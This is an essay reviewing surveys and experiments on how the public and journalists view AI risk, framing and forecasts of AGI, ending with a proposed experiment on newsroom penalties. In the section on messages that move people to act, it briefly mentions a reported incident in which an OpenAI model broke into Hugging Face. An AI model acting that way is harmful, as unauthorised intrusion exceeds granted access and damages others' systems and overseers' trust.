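Americans are unusually worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI*, which Pew published in October 2025, reports a survey of 25 countries from that spring. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about half in the United States, Italy and Australia, but only 16% in South Korea.

South Koreans might be calmer because they expect less from AI, or because they expect a lot and like the idea. Pew's question was about the use of AI in daily life, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But answers vary so much between countries that an American poll can't be a measure of what "the public" thinks. Reporters in Seoul and New York are presumably writing for different audiences, even when they cover the same model.

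### What people think other people believe

Pollsters usually ask people for their own opinions about AI. To look for pluralistic ignorance, they would also have to ask people to guess what others believe, for example how many Americans worry about AI threatening human survival.

Politico asked whether AI leaders' warnings are a marketing stunt, and 26% of Americans dismissed them as one. Most didn't, but the question doesn't measure whether people know that most Americans don't dismiss the warnings. Someone who reads a lot of scornful posts about AI could easily overestimate how many do.

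These polls suggest that a reporter who tells a general American audience that AI could be dangerous probably won't outrage the average reader, because most Americans already accept that possibility. The reporter's colleagues may think differently, and the polls didn't cover newsrooms. The public's reaction is also harder to predict if a reporter says that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work, because only 39% of adults expected even a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

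## What experiments show about messages, messengers and social judgement

Experiments can show why people think what they do about AI, which polls rarely do. Researchers randomly assign the messages people read, so a large difference between the groups afterward probably comes from the message. They have tested alarming headlines, forecasts with different dates, and the same message from different speakers. They have also tested how people judge colleagues who use AI, but apparently not how people judge colleagues who expect AGI.

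### Whether talk of extinction distracts readers

Many critics say that stories about extinction make people care less about the harm AI is doing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some saw no headlines. The others saw five headlines with their opening lines, all on one subject: existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

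Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and hardly changed in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

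The second experiment produced the only real sign of distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines did nothing. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistically significant. The third, larger experiment found no drop.

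This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted that result. When she announced it on social media, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but calls that phrase "totally inappropriate".

The experiments provide much less evidence about newsrooms and governments. Participants could give every danger a high rating, but an editor has only one front page and a legislator has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The AI Now Institute's complaint was mainly about governments, so the experiments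 don't refute it. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing more distant problems doesn't necessarily make people less alert to today's.

### Messages that raise concern and messages that move people to act

A single sentence about AI changes opinions only slightly. In 2021, Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors at the University of Delaware told some Americans that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and told others that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group and 55% in the second, compared with 58% among people who read neither sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

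Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found similarly modest effects in Germany. The 862 people who read a news-style article trusted AI more when the article was about AI's progress than when it was about its risks. Among another 868 people, who got the information from a chatbot, the progress framing increased trust only indirectly, by making them less afraid.

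People who campaign for AI regulation want to mobilize the public, not just change ratings slightly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilizing them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the best themes. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

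Hoes and Gilardi's participants became somewhat more concerned after reading about catastrophe, which fits poorly with the idea that people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. But people can accept that a danger is real without wanting to do anything about it, as many voters in The Argument's poll apparently did. Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for a useful slogan because they work for advocacy and policy organizations that want the public to act. A reporter has no reason to drop an accurate story because it makes a poor slogan.

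A real example may help people take the danger of AI seriously. The research firm Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped regarding talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

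This fits Katja Grace's observation that people find it easier to raise an alarming subject when they have something to point to. But the firm didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which alone may have won over some skeptics.

### Telling people that AGI is near

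Nearly all these messages were about danger. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University came closer to testing the rapid-progress view in a study of 2,440 American adults, summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024, they told three groups that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

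Reading a forecast with a nearer date generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and it didn't make them more willing to limit automation, retrain workers or pay everyone a basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in support for any policy.

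Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the others, though they didn't test this, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The result could also be due to chance, because with about 600 people in each group, one forecast's effect can be statistically significant and another's just miss, even if the two are nearly the same.

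If people did disbelieve the early dates, they may not believe a reporter who says AGI is two years away, but that is different from ridiculing the reporter. The experiment also took place before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and well before the mathematical results of 2026. Readers who know about those results might now take a near date more seriously.

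Specialists can be hard to persuade too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of people with at least a year of relevant work experience or a master's-level understanding of machine learning. They rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. Some read Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects rapid progress, and others read the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns of AI's dangers. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly, probably because specialists have already met the usual arguments.

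Much larger changes followed a public talk and discussion at Harvard University. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject beforehand. However, there was no comparison group, and people who attend a talk about AI and extinction are unusual. Half of this audience already put the risk at 50% or more. Some may also have been responding to the people around them as well as to the argument.

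None of these studies reports an effect that lasted beyond the survey or the event. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one of their experiments from the later ones, and Menon and Zhang questioned each person only once. A quarter-point rise in concern could disappear by the next morning, or grow as someone reads similar headlines every day for a year. Researchers can conclude only that one more message, on top of everything a person has already heard about AI, makes a small difference for at least a few minutes.

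### Whether the speaker matters

If boundary-work explains whom people listen to, the same claim should persuade more people when it comes from someone with credentials. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested something close to this on 2,142 Americans. Participants read a message from either a scientist or a journalist, saying either that AI would help the environment or that it would harm it. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

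| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message mattered a great deal, but the speaker hardly mattered. Among the many other outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the speaker affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled refrigerator.

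These effects are large. The negative message moved people by about 15% of the scale, while Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines moved people by about 7% of the scale in their study. Many people had probably never considered whether AI was good for the environment, and newly formed opinions are easier to change.

The finding may not carry over to claims about AGI. The journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. People who say that data centers use a lot of electricity also don't risk being called cultists. Credentials might matter much more when the claim sounds crazy.

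AI researchers may also have less authority with the public than other scientists. In an American survey from 2023 to 2025, *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that respondents viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences.

Other comparisons of speakers are harder to interpret. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men said different things, so voters may have preferred the message, the speaker or both. Zhang (2026) published a dataset from an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that covers six sources of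 information about AI risk, including governments, scientists, AI companies and traditional media. The experiment also varied how visible the risks were, which left only about 53 people in each of its 12 groups, too few to detect anything but large differences.

None of these experiments varied whether participants were told that the speaker would profit from being believed, and none used a former employee as the speaker. So there is no experimental evidence on whether Jacob Coxon persuaded more people because he had given up his Anthropic shares, or whether viewers discount a warning from an executive who still owns some. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding or removing one sentence about the speaker's shares.

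Delivering a message can also make a speaker less credible, which is closer to the penalty Kevin Roose described. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about AI, some neutral and some exaggerated. Exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower credibility ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources, but the researchers couldn't assign anxiety at random, and people who distrust the news may already be more anxious. The videos were about finance and self-driving cars, and viewers were rating strangers on a screen, whereas a reporter who worries about a social penalty is usually thinking of colleagues.

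### The penalty for using AI

Researchers have studied how colleagues judge people who use AI much more thoroughly than how they judge people who take rapid AI progress seriously. Jessica Reif of Duke University said in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* that she became interested after employees at several organizations told her they hesitated to use AI because of what others might think. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) conclude that using AI "carries social costs".

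In the 2024 conference poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, employees expected others to think them lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Participants who judged such employees did rate them worse on all three counts than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task that gave participants a stake in choosing well, those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

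Other researchers have found the same penalty in particular jobs. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictional family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be colder and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Younger participants penalized AI use more. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that employees are less inclined to help a coworker who works with AI.

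These results concern how people judge employees who use AI, so they don't prove that journalists lose standing for taking AGI seriously. An employee who uses AI may have done less of the work, so colleagues suspect laziness or a lack of skill. A reporter who predicts AGI may have worked very hard on the prediction, and Roose's critics called him a stooge and an imbecile, not lazy. Using AI and expecting rapid progress also don't always go together. A programmer may rely on Claude all day and think AGI is fifty years off, while someone who fears superintelligence may refuse to use a chatbot.

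Reif and colleagues' method is more useful here than their result. They measured both how employees expected to be judged for using AI and how other people actually judged AI users, so they could tell a real penalty from pluralistic ignorance, in which people misread what others think. Employees who hid their use of AI had understood their colleagues fairly well. Journalists who keep quiet about AGI may understand their own colleagues equally well, or may be badly mistaken.

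### An experiment that would test the penalty for expecting AGI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people think less of a journalist who expects AGI soon. It wouldn't be hard to design one. Researchers could show working journalists a profile of an invented technology reporter with ten years' experience, a few awards and some sample headlines. The profiles would differ only in one sentence from an interview. In one version, the reporter expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within five years. In another, the reporter thinks this is many decades away. In a neutral version, the reporter talks about finding sources.

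Each journalist would see only one version, because anyone who saw all three would guess the purpose. They would rate the reporter's competence, judgement and independence from AI companies, and say whether they would want the reporter on a major story. If both forecasts lowered the ratings, the cause would probably be journalists' dislike of forecasting, which Julia Angwin and Charlie Warzel share. If only the forecast of early AGI lowered them, journalists would be penalising the rapid-progress view. Further versions could have the reporter expect abundance or disaster, to test whether sounding frightened lowers the ratings further.

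The journalists would then guess the average rating that other journalists gave the same profile, and receive a small payment if they were accurate. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 10. The table uses made-up numbers for how far the reporter who expects AGI soon scores below the neutral one.

| Actual gap | Gap that journalists guess | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | There is no penalty, and nobody expects one |
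| 1.5 | 1.5 | The penalty is real, and journalists know about it |
| 0 | 1.5 | Journalists wrongly think their colleagues disapprove |
| 1.5 | 0 | The penalty is real, but journalists don't see it coming |

The third row would indicate pluralistic ignorance, though the same result could also appear if journalists were too polite to admit their own contempt and attributed it to everyone else. To address this, the researchers could adapt Reif and colleagues' hiring task by asking participants which of two reporters should receive a real grant, so that choosing out of politeness would deny the money to a better candidate.

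Finding enough journalists would be the hardest part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people per version. Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 journalists per version, or 1,200 for all three. Members of the public would be much easier to recruit, but they don't hire reporters or decide which stories run.

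The answer might also depend on the year. Roose complained of a penalty in March 2025, before the proofs of 2026 and before network newscasts led with warnings about AI. Even if the experiment found no penalty today, he could have been right about newsrooms in 2025.
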